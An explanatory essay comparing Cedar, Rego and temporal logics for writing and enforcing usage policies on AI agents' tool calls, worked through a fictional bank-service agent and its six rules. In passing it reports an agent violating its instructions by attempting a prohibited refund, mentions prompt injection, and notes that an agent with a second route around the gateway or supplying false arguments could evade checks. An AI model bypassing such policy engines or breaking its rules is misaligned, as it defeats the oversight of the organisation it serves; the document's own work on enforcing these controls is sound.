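# What Access-Control Languages and Temporal Logics Can Express in Usage Policies for AI Agents

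## Usage policies, tool calls and the decision before each call

A usage policy for an AI agent is a set of written rules about what the agent may do with the tools an organisation gives it. The agent is a large language model joined to software that can take actions such as looking up an account, moving money or sending an email. Many of the rules already exist for human staff, such as "verify the customer before moving money" or "no more than three refunds an hour". A program that has to allow or refuse each action automatically cannot fill in what these rules leave unstated, as a human employee can, so someone must restate them in a formal language, one with a fixed grammar and meaning.

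Formal languages differ in which rules they can state. Authorization languages such as Cedar and Rego come from access control and evaluate one request at a time, while temporal logics describe sequences of events. This difference began to matter in practice when vendors started offering rule-checking for agents as a product. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), Amazon's cloud division made its version generally available on 3 March 2026, with rules written in Cedar. A few months later it released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions on the agent's earlier actions.

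### From the model's text to a running tool

A language model only produces text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. An example call to a weather service in the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, consists of the name `get_weather` and the location "New York". The result contains content and a flag, `isError`, that marks failure.

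*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's work as a loop. The host program sends the model a prompt and gets text back. If the text contains a tool call, the program passes the call to a tool runner, which executes the function and may change stored data. The program then appends the function's output to the prompt, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model answers without a tool call.

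Only the execution step reaches anything outside the conversation, so the natural place for a check is just before it, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues. A *policy engine* is a program outside the model that permits or denies each tool call at that point. It bases its decision on the request (who is asking, which tool, what arguments) and the *context*, which is data the host program sends with the request about the circumstances, such as the time of day. Some engines also use a record of earlier events.

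AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the product handles a tool call. The gateway receives the call, and the engine fetches the earlier events that its policies refer to, evaluates the policies, and forwards or refuses the call. After a successful run, the system adds the action and its result to the record. A call passes only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so calls to a tool that no rule covers are refused.

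One could instead put the rules in the model's instructions, but a model may ignore them, either by mistake or because somebody planted contrary instructions in text it reads (prompt injection). Kamath and colleagues tested agents on simulated retail customers. One customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card that had paid, which the instructions prohibited, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund anyway. That model scored 77.4% for conformance to the policies and GPT-5 scored 83.7%; with a formal check on each call, both reached 100%. These are 2025 models, and later ones may well follow instructions better. The case for a separate check does not depend on the exact rate, though, because the engine's verdict on a given call is the same whatever the model has read.

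AWS writes that an agent cannot bypass policies at the gateway, which is true only of calls that go through the gateway. An agent with a second route to the same bank system, such as a command line, would escape the check. An engine also can only allow or refuse a call, not change it. As AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* points out, it therefore cannot enforce a rule to redact Social Security numbers before storing a dispute note.

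### Events and sessions

An engine needs a record of past events to apply rules about them. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event for each tool. A *request* event holds the arguments of a call. A *response* event records that the tool returned successfully, and holds both the arguments and the output. An *error* event records that the engine denied the call or that the tool failed, and holds only the arguments. A rule's meaning depends on which kind of event it uses. For example, "after a verification" could mean after the agent requested one or after one came back positive, and the second meaning requires the response event because only that event contains the result.

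AWS's documents are inconsistent about whether a refused call produces a request event. The event definitions describe a request event "for each authorized request", while the guide to writing rules in plain English counts refused attempts too. Suppose an agent is limited to three refunds an hour, has used all three, and retries every ten minutes. If refused attempts produce no request event, the agent can refund again as soon as its early refunds are an hour old. If they do produce one, each retry prolongs the lockout, which lasts until the agent stops trying for a while. In the bank example below, every call the agent makes produces a request event, whether or not it is refused.

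A *session* is a group of tool calls whose events go into one record that the engine can check as a whole. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, the calling program labels each request with a session identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. The Model Context Protocol used to supply its own sessions, but its revision of 28 July 2026 removed them, according to its *Key Changes* (2026), so whoever runs the agent has to decide by other means which calls belong together. A rule about the past can cover only the events grouped this way. AWS gives the example of a cap of ten transfers a day for one customer, counted over all of that customer's simultaneous sessions. An engine that can check only one session's record at a time cannot enforce this cap, however the rule is phrased.

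### Traces, policies and what it means to express a rule

A *trace* is the time-stamped sequence of events that a system records while an agent works: (e₁, t₁), (e₂, t₂), …, (eₙ, tₙ), where each e is a request, response or error event and the times never decrease. Researchers differ in what they record. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, store one entry per call, with its name, arguments, result and position. Kamath and colleagues add data that the system looks up just before the call, such as who owns an order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also includes the messages between user and agent, but not the model's internal reasoning. These differences matter for a bank, because a trace with one entry per finished call doesn't show a transfer that is still in progress, and a position in a sequence doesn't show how many minutes have passed.

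Mathematically, a *policy* is the set of traces it accepts. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this definition to infinite traces, which are convenient for theorems, but the traces in the bank example are finite because a bank's records end. A *clause* is one rule of a written policy that an agent can obey or break independently of the others. It is also a set of traces, those in which the agent obeys the rule. A sentence can contain several clauses or none. In an AWS example, one sentence restricts refunds both to business hours and to $2,500, which makes two clauses. An instruction to always act in the customer's best financial interest contains no clauses, because it puts no condition on any particular action.

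An engine applies its rules to individual calls, but the rules also determine a set of traces. A trace is in the set if the rules permit every call that reached a tool, at the point where it was made. A refused call therefore doesn't exclude a trace from the set, and Ray likewise treats a blocked action as a step without external effect. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, works in the opposite direction, from sequences to individual calls. Its policies describe allowable sequences of calls, and it permits a call only if the history so far, with that call added, is the beginning of one of them.

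A language *expresses* a clause if some policy in it accepts the same traces as the clause. In symbols, ⟦p⟧ = C for some policy p in the language, where C is the clause's set of traces and ⟦p⟧ is the set that p accepts.

A language expresses a clause only if one of its policies accepts exactly the traces the clause allows. Suppose a clause allows transfers only after an identity check. A policy that refuses all transfers blocks the unverified ones, but it also rejects traces in which the customer passed the check before the transfer. A policy that permits all transfers accepts traces in which no check took place. A language that offers only these two policies does not express the clause, though a cautious bank might settle for refusing all transfers.

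InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood has four ready-made operators. They test whether something happened in a period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved and what the total was. All four are shorthand for longer formulas in a core logic, so they make some rules shorter without changing which clauses the language can express.

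Some rules can be written in a policy language but not enforced by an engine that decides before each call. Ray's example is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". When the agent proposes the payment, the confirmation has not happened yet. If the engine allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the engine cannot take the money back. If it refuses, it may have blocked an agent that was about to confirm. Elkoussy and Perez can write rules of this form in their language, such as one that every search must eventually lead to a citation, but for this reason they check them only after the run has ended. A language may also be unable to express a rule that an engine could easily enforce. AWS gives the example of refusing wire transfers at weekends and on federal bank holidays, which an engine with a calendar could do, but which Dogwood cannot express because it provides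 no way to get the day of the week.

### A bank-service agent and its six rules

A fictional bank-service agent makes the comparison concrete. It resembles the retail-bank agent in AWS's guide, which has five of these eight tools.

| Tool | Purpose | Arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity` | check that the caller is the account holder | account | verified: yes or no |
| `transfer` | move money to another account | account, destination, amount | confirmation |
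| `refund` | reverse a charge | account, charge, amount | refunded: yes or no |
| `request_approval` | ask a supervisor to approve a charge | charge | approved: yes or no |
| `open_fraud_file` | start a fraud investigation | account | file number |
| `send_email` | send an email | recipient, text | sent: yes or no |
| `file_dispute` | open a dispute about a charge | account, charge | case number |
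| `notify_customer` | send the customer a notice about a dispute | case number, text | delivered: yes or no |

The bank gives the agent six rules:

- SIZE RULE: no refund above $2,500.
- VERIFICATION RULE: no transfer unless identity was verified for that account in the last 15 minutes.
- APPROVAL RULE: a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval of that charge, good for one refund.
- LIMIT RULES: at most three refund attempts per account in an hour, and transfers totalling at most $5,000 in an hour.
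- OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE: after opening a fraud file, no email outside the bank.
- NOTICE RULE: every dispute filed is followed by a notice to the customer within 24 hours.

Even these short sentences need careful reading. The SIZE RULE allows a refund of exactly $2,500 if the tool counts in dollars, but if it counts in cents, the same number sets a ceiling of $25. An hour means the sixty minutes up to the call being decided, not the hour on the clock. Only a successful refund uses up the approval. The LIMIT RULES are two clauses, one for refunds and one for transfers. The refund limit counts "attempts", including failed and refused ones, "per account". The transfer limit doesn't specify whether failed and refused transfers count, or whose transfers to count. AWS advises policy writers to specify such details in the sentence itself, because counting three transfers by one caller is a different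 policy from counting three against one account.

None of the six depends on the meaning of free text. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* puts rules that do, such as a ban on insulting emails, in a separate class that a monitor of structured events cannot check.

Here is a short trace from one session.

| Time | Event | Tool | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | request | `verify_identity` | account 4410 |
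| 10:00:02 | response | `verify_identity` | account 4410; verified: yes |
| 10:03:10 | request | `file_dispute` | account 4410, charge C17 |
| 10:03:11 | response | `file_dispute` | account 4410, charge C17; case D9 |
| 10:05:00 | request | `request_approval` | charge C17 |
| 10:07:40 | response | `request_approval` | charge C17; approved: yes |
| 10:08:05 | request | `refund` | account 4410, charge C17, $800 |
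| 10:08:09 | error | `refund` | account 4410, charge C17, $800 |
| 10:09:00 | request | `refund` | account 4410, charge C17, $800 |
| 10:09:03 | response | `refund` | account 4410, charge C17, $800; refunded: yes |
| 10:20:30 | request | `refund` | account 4410, charge C17, $800 |

The agent has requested the same refund three times. The first request failed because the payment system was down, the second succeeded, and the third, which now awaits a decision, would pay the customer twice.

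That last request contains everything needed to check it against the SIZE RULE. The amount is $800, and nothing that happened before 10:20:30 could change the answer. A policy is *stateless* if its decision depends only on the current request and the data supplied with it, so a stateless policy can handle this rule.

The request alone is not enough to check the APPROVAL RULE. It shows an amount above $500, so the rule applies, and it names the charge. Only other rows show whether a supervisor approved that charge and whether an earlier refund has used up the approval. The request at 10:20:30 violates the rule, although one with the same arguments satisfied it at 10:09:00, because the response at 10:09:03 shows that the earlier refund succeeded and used up the approval. If that refund had failed as well, the request at 10:20:30 would satisfy the rule despite the later time. For a refund of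 $300, the request alone would be enough, since the rule would not apply.

To check the refund limit, the engine has to count the refund attempts on the account. This is the third attempt on account 4410 within an hour, which the limit allows. Even if the engine refuses this attempt because it lacks a fresh approval, the attempt will still count toward the limit when the engine checks the next one.

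The last request is for a refund, which cannot break the VERIFICATION RULE, the transfer limit or the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE, so the engine can rule those out from the tool's name alone. The name would not be enough if the last request were for a transfer or an email. A transfer from the same account at 10:20:30 would break the VERIFICATION RULE because the latest identity check would be more than twenty minutes old, and the engine could determine that only from the second row. An email request would show the recipient but not whether the agent had opened a fraud file.

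Compliance with the NOTICE RULE is also undecided, but for a different reason. The agent filed a dispute at 10:03 and has until 10:03 the next day to notify the customer, which it has not yet done. Neither the last request nor the whole trace shows whether it will comply, and refusing the refund would not help get the notice sent.

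## What Cedar and Rego can decide from a single request

The SIZE RULE is the only one of the bank's six rules that a policy engine can always check from the request alone. Authorization languages suit this kind of rule because access control usually means deciding whether a given user may do a given thing to a given object. Two open-source examples are Amazon's Cedar and Rego, the language of the general-purpose policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). Neither keeps a record of earlier requests. They differ in how much a rule can compute from the data it receives, and in how much a bank can prove about its rules before relying on them.

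### Permit and forbid rules in Cedar

A Cedar request consists of a *principal* (who wants to act), an *action*, a *resource* (what the action affects) and a *context*. For an agent's tool call, AWS uses the signed-in user as the principal, the tool as the action and the gateway as the resource, and puts the call's arguments in the context. The host program can also supply *entities*, which are records of users, teams, accounts and so on, with their attributes and group memberships.

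Each Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid`, followed by a scope that can limit it to certain principals, actions or resources. Conditions may come after the scope. A rule applies only if its `when` conditions are true and its `unless` conditions are false. The bank could write the SIZE RULE like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
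unless { context.input has amount && context.input.amount <= 2500 };
```

The permit rule allows refunds in general. The forbid rule blocks every refund unless the call has an amount and that amount is at most 2,500. The example assumes whole dollars, because Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers. A tool that takes dollars and cents would need Cedar's decimal type.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, define how the rules combine. For a request ρ and entity data μ,

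allow(ρ, μ) ⇔ (some permit rule applies to ρ, μ) ∧ ¬(some forbid rule applies to ρ, μ).

With these two rules, the engine allows an $800 refund and refuses a $3,000 one. It also refuses every transfer, because no rule permits transfers. The order of the rules makes no difference. If a later rule permits supervisors to refund any amount, the engine still refuses the $3,000 refund, because one applicable forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules.

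The forbid rule is unsafe without the test `context.input has amount`. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that a rule raises an error when it reads a missing value, and that the engine ignores any rule that raises an error. Ignoring a permit rule is safe because Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, but ignoring a forbid rule can let a call through. If the bank had written the condition as `when { context.input.amount > 2500 }`, a refund call with no amount would raise an error, the engine would ignore the forbid rule, and the permit rule would allow the call.

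Cedar's validator catches most such mistakes in advance. It checks the rules against a *schema*, which lists the entity types, actions and attributes that can occur. It rejects a rule that reads an optional attribute without first testing that the attribute is present. In Amazon's agent product, a generator builds the schema from the tools' descriptions.

### What Cedar leaves out, and what a solver can then prove

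A Cedar condition can compare values, add and subtract integers, multiply an integer by a constant, and test whether something belongs to a set or group. Its only pattern operator for text is `like`, in which `*` stands for any characters. For example, `context.input.recipient like "*@bank.example"` tests whether the recipient's email address is inside the bank. Cedar has no regular expressions, which are usually used to check finer patterns such as "two letters and then six digits". It also has no loops, and a rule cannot change anything, so a rule cannot add one to a counter each time the agent makes a refund.

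AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives speed and clarity as the reasons Cedar has no loops or side effects. Without loops, the time to evaluate a policy grows in proportion to its size in common cases, and with the square of its size at worst. The engine can evaluate rules in parallel, and a reader can consider them in any order, because rules have no side effects.

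These omissions also let a program translate every Cedar policy into a logical formula and give it to an SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories"). A solver of this kind looks for values that make a formula true, where the formula may involve numbers, text and sets. The translation treats the parts of the request as unknowns. For the two refund rules, let h mean that the call has an amount and let x be that amount. The forbid rule applies when ¬(h ∧ x ≤ 2500), so the rules allow a refund exactly when h ∧ x ≤ 2500. To find out whether a refund above $2,500 could ever get through, the solver looks for a solution to

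h ∧ x ≤ 2500 ∧ x > 2500.

There is none. This answer holds for all 2⁶⁴ values a Cedar integer can take, whereas a bank that tested its rules on sample requests would cover only a few of them.

Groups are harder to translate. In a real organisation, no group contains itself, and a member of an inner group also belongs to the outer one. If the formula leaves these facts out, the solver may report impossible situations, such as two teams that are each inside the other. If the formula states them for every possible group, the solver may never reach an answer. Because Cedar has no loops, a rule can refer to only a limited number of entities, and Cutler and colleagues showed that it is enough to state the facts for those. They proved that the analysis then always reaches an answer, misses no difference between two policies and reports no false ones.

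In tests, the analysis checked whether a rewritten set of policies still allowed the same requests as the original. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to run after every edit. But the policy sets were small. The one for a document-sharing application had five policies.

Such checks are useful because readers can misjudge the effect of a small change to a rule. In an example from AWS, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but the rule now allows more discounts, including one on an order for 73 limited-edition items. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive.

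Language models make similar mistakes when they write the rules. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 write Cedar policies for 375 sets of requirements, with one attempt at each. Almost all the policies were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's passed every solver check. In one of their examples, finance managers may issue payments only in business hours, and only for approved invoices unless the request comes from the company's own network. Writing the network exception as a separate permit rule, which is an obvious approach, would also allow payments from that network at midnight, because each permit rule works independently of the others.

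Models write correct policies more often when they are shown which of the solver's checks failed. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns each failed check to the model, and it reached a policy that passed in all 221 tasks. On 200 tasks with an independently prepared correct policy, the system's policy was equivalent to the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

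A solver can only compare formulas with other formulas. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants to let her band download her new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. The checks use the same schema as the policy, so they contain the same mistake, and only a person or model reviewing the schema can notice it.

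### Rego's searches through structured data

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* traces Rego to Datalog, a language for querying databases with logical rules. A Datalog rule states a conclusion and its conditions, as in "employee e may handle account a if e works at branch b and branch b holds a". The engine searches the stored facts for values of e, a and b that meet all the conditions. Rego extends this method to JSON, a common format for nested data, so a rule can search lists and records inside other records.

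A Rego policy reads from two documents. As Open Policy Agent explains, `input` arrives with each query, and for an agent it would hold the tool call. `data` holds what the host loaded beforehand, such as a list of branches and their staff, along with the results of other rules. The SIZE RULE looks like this:

```
package bank

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.args.amount <= 2500
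}
```

Every line of the body must hold. If there were several rules named `allow`, any one of them would be enough. Rego has no built-in permit or forbid and gives the name `allow` no special meaning, so the host program must query `allow` and treat `false` as a refusal. If the amount is missing, the comparison has no value, the body fails and the default applies. If the bank instead wrote a prohibition such as `deny if input.args.amount > 2500`, the rule would not deny a call without an amount, which is the same problem as in Cedar.

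Rego can express some single-request rules that Cedar cannot. Suppose the bank replaces its refund tool with one that takes a list of charges, and the $2,500 limit applies to their total. In Rego, one line checks this:

```
sum([c.amount | some c in input.args.charges]) <= 2500
```

The part in square brackets is a *comprehension*, which builds a list of the amounts, and `sum` adds them up. Curly brackets would build a set, which drops duplicates, so two charges of $1,500 would count as $1,500 and pass. Cedar has no operator that goes through a list of unknown length, so the host program would have to calculate the total and put it in the context.

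Rego also has regular expressions, functions that policy writers can define, and an `every` keyword for conditions that must hold for all members of a list. It does not have unlimited loops or recursion (rules that refer back to themselves). Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* explains that this is to ensure every evaluation ends. The built-in function `graph.reachable`, described in Open Policy Agent's *Graphs*, follows links as far as they go, so it can answer some questions that seem to need recursion, such as whether somebody belongs to a team within a team within a department.

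Another built-in function, `http.send`, fetches data from a web service during policy evaluation. A bank could use it to check whether an account is frozen. Identical calls within one decision return the same answer, but the next decision may get a different one. Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* warns against using the function to change anything in another system, because the engine may reuse a stored answer instead of sending the request again. A Rego policy can therefore read a record that another program keeps, but it can't reliably update one.

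This extra power makes Rego harder to analyse. Rego has negation and can search data of any size, so it can express any yes-or-no question that first-order logic can express about a finite database. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every such question, whether some database would make the answer yes. Cutler and colleagues also conclude that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build, but they argue from the fact that no algorithm can decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. That result depends on recursion, which Rego bans, so it does not apply directly.

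Simple Rego policies can still be analyzed, and the SIZE RULE above would be as easy to translate into a formula as the Cedar version. But with Rego, the bank loses the guarantee that the analysis will work for any rule it writes later. It can test its rules by using Rego's `with` keyword to replace the input with a made-up request, but tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of.

Cedar was also faster than Rego in tests that Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran on three example applications. The average speedup was 42.8 to 80.8 times, depending on the application. In the document-sharing application with 50 users, 50 groups, 50 documents and 50 folders, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. All three applications rely on nested groups, which Cedar handles with a built-in operator and Rego has to work out during evaluation. Rego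 scales much better if the application works out the group memberships beforehand. The difference hardly matters for an agent, because even 676 microseconds is far less than the two seconds the identity check takes in the bank's sample trace.

### Rules about the clock

Some rules depend on time but not on history. Suppose the bank adds a rule that the agent may make refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00. In Cedar, the host program can put the current hour in the context:

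```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has hour && context.hour >= 9 && context.hour < 17 };
```

In Rego, the policy can read the clock itself:

```
office_hours if {
    [hour, _, _] := time.clock([time.now_ns(), "America/New_York"])
    hour >= 9
    hour < 17
}
```

Adding the line `office_hours` to the body of `allow` completes the rule. A similar function, `time.weekday`, gives the day of the week, so Rego can express the ban on weekend wire transfers, which Dogwood cannot. To cover federal holidays, Rego would also need a list of dates in `data`.

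The office-hours rule gives the same answer at 10:20 whatever the agent did at 10:00. The VERIFICATION RULE also mentions time, but its 15-minute period starts from an earlier event, so the current time is not enough to decide it.

One AWS rule refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date. Although this sounds like a condition on the past, the engine can decide it from a single request because the order date is an argument of the refund call, so it only has to compare two dates it already has. However, the model writes the arguments, so an agent that gives a wrong date, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, can get an old order past the check. For a different rule, AWS distinguishes the customer's tier, which comes from a sign-in token that the model cannot alter, from the order quantity, which comes from the model.

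### The case that AWS makes for Cedar

AWS makes both Cedar and the agent product that uses it, so it has a commercial interest in defending the choice. In explaining it, AWS compares Cedar with plain English, which it considers too ambiguous, and with languages such as Python, which it considers too hard to analyse, but does not discuss Rego.

The main argument for Cedar is that a solver can check its rules for errors. When an administrator describes a rule in English, a language model drafts it in Cedar, and the solver checks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, the solver checks them together and rejects the set if it finds a logical error, such as a forbid rule that completely cancels a permit rule. Zhou and colleagues found that language models rarely write fully correct Cedar at the first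 attempt, which supports the case for these checks.

AWS adds that auditors without technical training can read Cedar, and that it evaluates quickly enough not to disrupt the agent's work. Readability is a matter of judgement, and Rego would probably be fast enough too. A more unusual benefit is that the engine can evaluate the rules before it knows a call's arguments. Before the gateway sends the agent its list of tools, it removes any that the rules would refuse whatever the arguments, so the model does not try to call them.

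Finally, AWS values predictability, so identical requests always get the same decision "regardless of evaluation order or system state". This makes the rules easier to trust but prevents them from expressing the VERIFICATION RULE.

### Two traces that end in the same request

Consider two sessions with the bank's agent. They differ only in whether an identity check took place.

| Time | Session A | Session B |
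|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | request: `verify_identity`, account 4410 | |
| 10:00:02 | response: `verify_identity`, account 4410; verified: yes | |
| 10:05:00 | request: `transfer`, $200 from 4410 to 7731 | request: `transfer`, $200 from 4410 to 7731 |
| 10:05:02 | response: `transfer`, confirmed | response: `transfer`, confirmed |

Session A obeys the VERIFICATION RULE and session B breaks it. The following premises are enough to show that no stateless policy expresses the rule:

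1. At 10:05:00 the engine receives the same information in both sessions: the same request, the same context and the same stored data.
2. The policy is stateless, so the same information leads to the same decision.
3. The rule allows the transfer in session A and prohibits it in session B.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the policy either permits the transfer in both sessions or refuses it in both. If it permits both transfers, it accepts the trace of session B, which the rule excludes. If it refuses both, it rejects the trace of session A, which the rule allows. Either way, the policy and the rule accept different sets of traces.

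Premise 3 is what the rule requires, so a bank that rejects it has chosen a different rule, such as refusing all transfers. Premise 2 is true of Cedar, which Cutler and colleagues designed to always return the same decision for the same request, entity data and set of policies. It is also true of Rego if "information" covers everything the policy reads, including the clock and any responses from `http.send`.

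Premise 1 requires the two transfers to happen at the same time of day. In the bank's earlier sample trace, the agent requests the same $800 refund at 10:09:00 and at 10:20:30, and only the first request satisfies the APPROVAL RULE. A stateless policy that refused all refunds after 10:15 would decide both requests correctly, but only by luck, since it would also refuse a properly approved refund at 10:20.

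The argument applies to any language whose decisions depend only on the same information, even if it is a full programming language. Rego's comprehensions, which handled the refund with several charges, therefore make no difference here. Similar pairs of sessions show that other bank rules have no stateless version either. For the APPROVAL RULE, a supervisor has approved the charge in only one of the two sessions. For the LIMIT RULES, the agent has used up its hourly allowance in only one, and for the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE, it has opened a fraud file in only one.

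The bank can avoid the problem by giving up premise 1, which assumes that the context carries no history. Suppose the host program adds the number of seconds since the last successful identity check on the account. The context then contains 298 in session A and no such number in session B, so the engine can tell the two apart, and the VERIFICATION RULE becomes an ordinary Cedar rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
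unless { context has seconds_since_verification
         && context.seconds_since_verification <= 900 };
```

The host could also store the time of the last check as an attribute of the account, or a Rego policy could fetch it with `http.send`. The number has to come from the host's own records, because a model that could supply it as an argument could also make it up. Code outside the Cedar rule must therefore find the right earlier event and calculate its age before each transfer. The bank can write that code itself or use an extension such as Dogwood.

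## Temporal and first-order logics over a trace

In a temporal logic, the VERIFICATION RULE can describe the earlier identity check, so the bank needs no separate code to find it. The simplest of these logics deal only with the order of events, while others also measure time, compare data and add up amounts. The more expressive ones tend to be harder to evaluate and analyse, so a bank has reason to use the least expressive one that covers its rules.

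### Order alone: LTLf

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs. It describes infinite sequences because some programs never stop. LTLf uses the same formulas for finite traces, such as the record of one session.

In LTLf, each position in the trace has a set of labels, and a formula can test only whether a label is present, not what the event contains. For the bank, `fraud_opened` could mark a successful response from `open_fraud_file`, and `outside_email` could mark a request to email an address outside the bank. Each label depends on a single event, so a stateless policy could compute it.

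Formulas combine labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with two temporal operators. For a trace with n positions, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define the operators at position i as follows:

- **next** φ is true if i < n and φ is true at position i + 1.
- φ **until** ψ is true if ψ is true at some position j from i to n, and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

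"Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ" and means that φ is true at the current position or a later one. "Always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ" and means that φ is true from the current position to the end of the trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1.

This is enough for the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE:

always (fraud_opened → always ¬outside_email)

A trace breaks this rule if some position has the label `fraud_opened` and a later one has `outside_email`. LTLf can also express a weak version of the NOTICE RULE, without the deadline and without matching the notice to the dispute:

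always (dispute_filed → eventually notice_delivered)

Some formulas mean something different in LTLf than in LTL. Over an infinite trace, "always eventually φ" means that φ is true infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that over a finite trace it means only that φ is true at the last position, because no position follows it. If a policy writer reused a rule such as "always eventually save a backup" from a system that never stops, the rule would check only the last event of each session.

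### Counting in twos

LTLf can count up to a fixed number. "No more than three refunds in a session" is the negation of "eventually a refund, and after it another, and after it another, and after it another". But it cannot express "an even number of refunds".

To see why, consider traces that consist only of identical refund requests. All positions have the same labels, so they differ only in how many positions follow them. A formula without "next" has the same value at all of them. "Next true" is false only at the last position, and "next next true" is false only at the last two. A formula with k uses of "next" has the same value at every position except possibly the last k. "Until" doesn't distinguish any more positions, because it only searches through positions that look alike. The formula therefore has the same value on a trace of k + 1 refunds as on a trace of k + 2, although only one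 of those numbers is even.

A bank might want an auditor to see every even-numbered refund, while leaving review of the others optional. Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that LTL cannot express a condition of this form, as *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) recounts.

The limit follows from the fact that LTLf has exactly the same power as first-order logic over finite traces, in which variables stand for positions and formulas can compare them with <. For example, "eventually φ" at position x becomes ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ φ(y)). Picking out every second position takes monadic second-order logic, a stronger logic in which a variable can also stand for a set of positions. Regular expressions and finite automata have the same power as this stronger logic. For example, an automaton with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", can decide whether the number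 of refunds is even.

De Giacomo and Vardi propose LDLf, a logic that adds regular expressions to LTLf. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete in both logics, so the added expressiveness does not put this problem in a higher complexity class. None of the bank's six rules requires that expressiveness.

### Looking backwards

People usually state permissions by looking back, as in "no transfer unless identity was verified". Past-time operators follow this wording. At position i:

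- **previous** φ is true if i > 1 and φ is true at position i − 1.
- φ **since** ψ is true if ψ is true at some position j ≤ i, and φ is true at every position after j, up to and including i.
- **once** φ is short for "true since φ", so φ is true now or was true earlier.

Ignoring the account and the 15 minutes, the VERIFICATION RULE becomes

always (transfer → once verified)

The same rule without past-time operators is

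(¬transfer until verified) ∨ always ¬transfer

Either no transfer occurs before the first verification, or no transfer occurs at all. The two formulas accept the same traces, which is an instance of a general result. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) notes that adding past-time operators to LTL does not increase its expressive power. For finite traces, *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) states that formulas that use only past-time operators, evaluated at the last position, define the same sets of traces as LTLf.

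These results are about whole traces. In the middle of a trace, "once verified" depends on earlier positions, which a future-only formula cannot refer to, so it has no future-only equivalent there. The equivalence holds when the future-only formula starts at position 1, because it then covers the whole trace.

Past-time operators can make a formula much shorter. In the worst case, translating between future-only and past-only formulas, in either direction, makes a formula at least exponentially longer. The choice between them also affects the size of the automaton that checks the rule. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives a doubly exponential blow-up for turning LTLf formulas into automata and a singly exponential one for past-only formulas.

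Past-time formulas are also easy to evaluate as events arrive, because

φ since ψ is true now ⇔ ψ is true now, or φ is true now and (φ since ψ) was true at the previous position.

An engine therefore needs to store only one bit for each "since", however long the session becomes.

Looking backwards also lets the engine keep permitting legitimate calls after a refusal. Suppose the agent has opened a fraud file and then asks to send an outside email, which the engine refuses. The request stays in the record, so the formula that starts with "always" is false for the rest of the session, although no email left the bank. An engine that required it to be true would refuse every later call. It is better to write the rule as always (outside_email → ¬once fraud_opened) and have the engine check only the part in brackets, and only for the newest request. The engine can then still permit a refund after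 refusing the email.

### Time windows

The formulas so far cannot express "in the last 15 minutes". Suppose the agent verifies the customer at 10:00 in two sessions, then makes a transfer at 10:05 in one and at 10:20 in the other. The bank's rule allows only the 10:05 transfer, but both traces have the same labels in the same order, so every LTLf formula has the same value on both.

A bank could work around this by recording a clock tick every second as an event of its own. The formula would then have to count up to 900 ticks, and the record would consist mostly of ticks. *Metric temporal logic* instead attaches an interval to "until" and "since", as *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) describes. With times in seconds, the rule becomes

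always (transfer → once[0, 900] verified)

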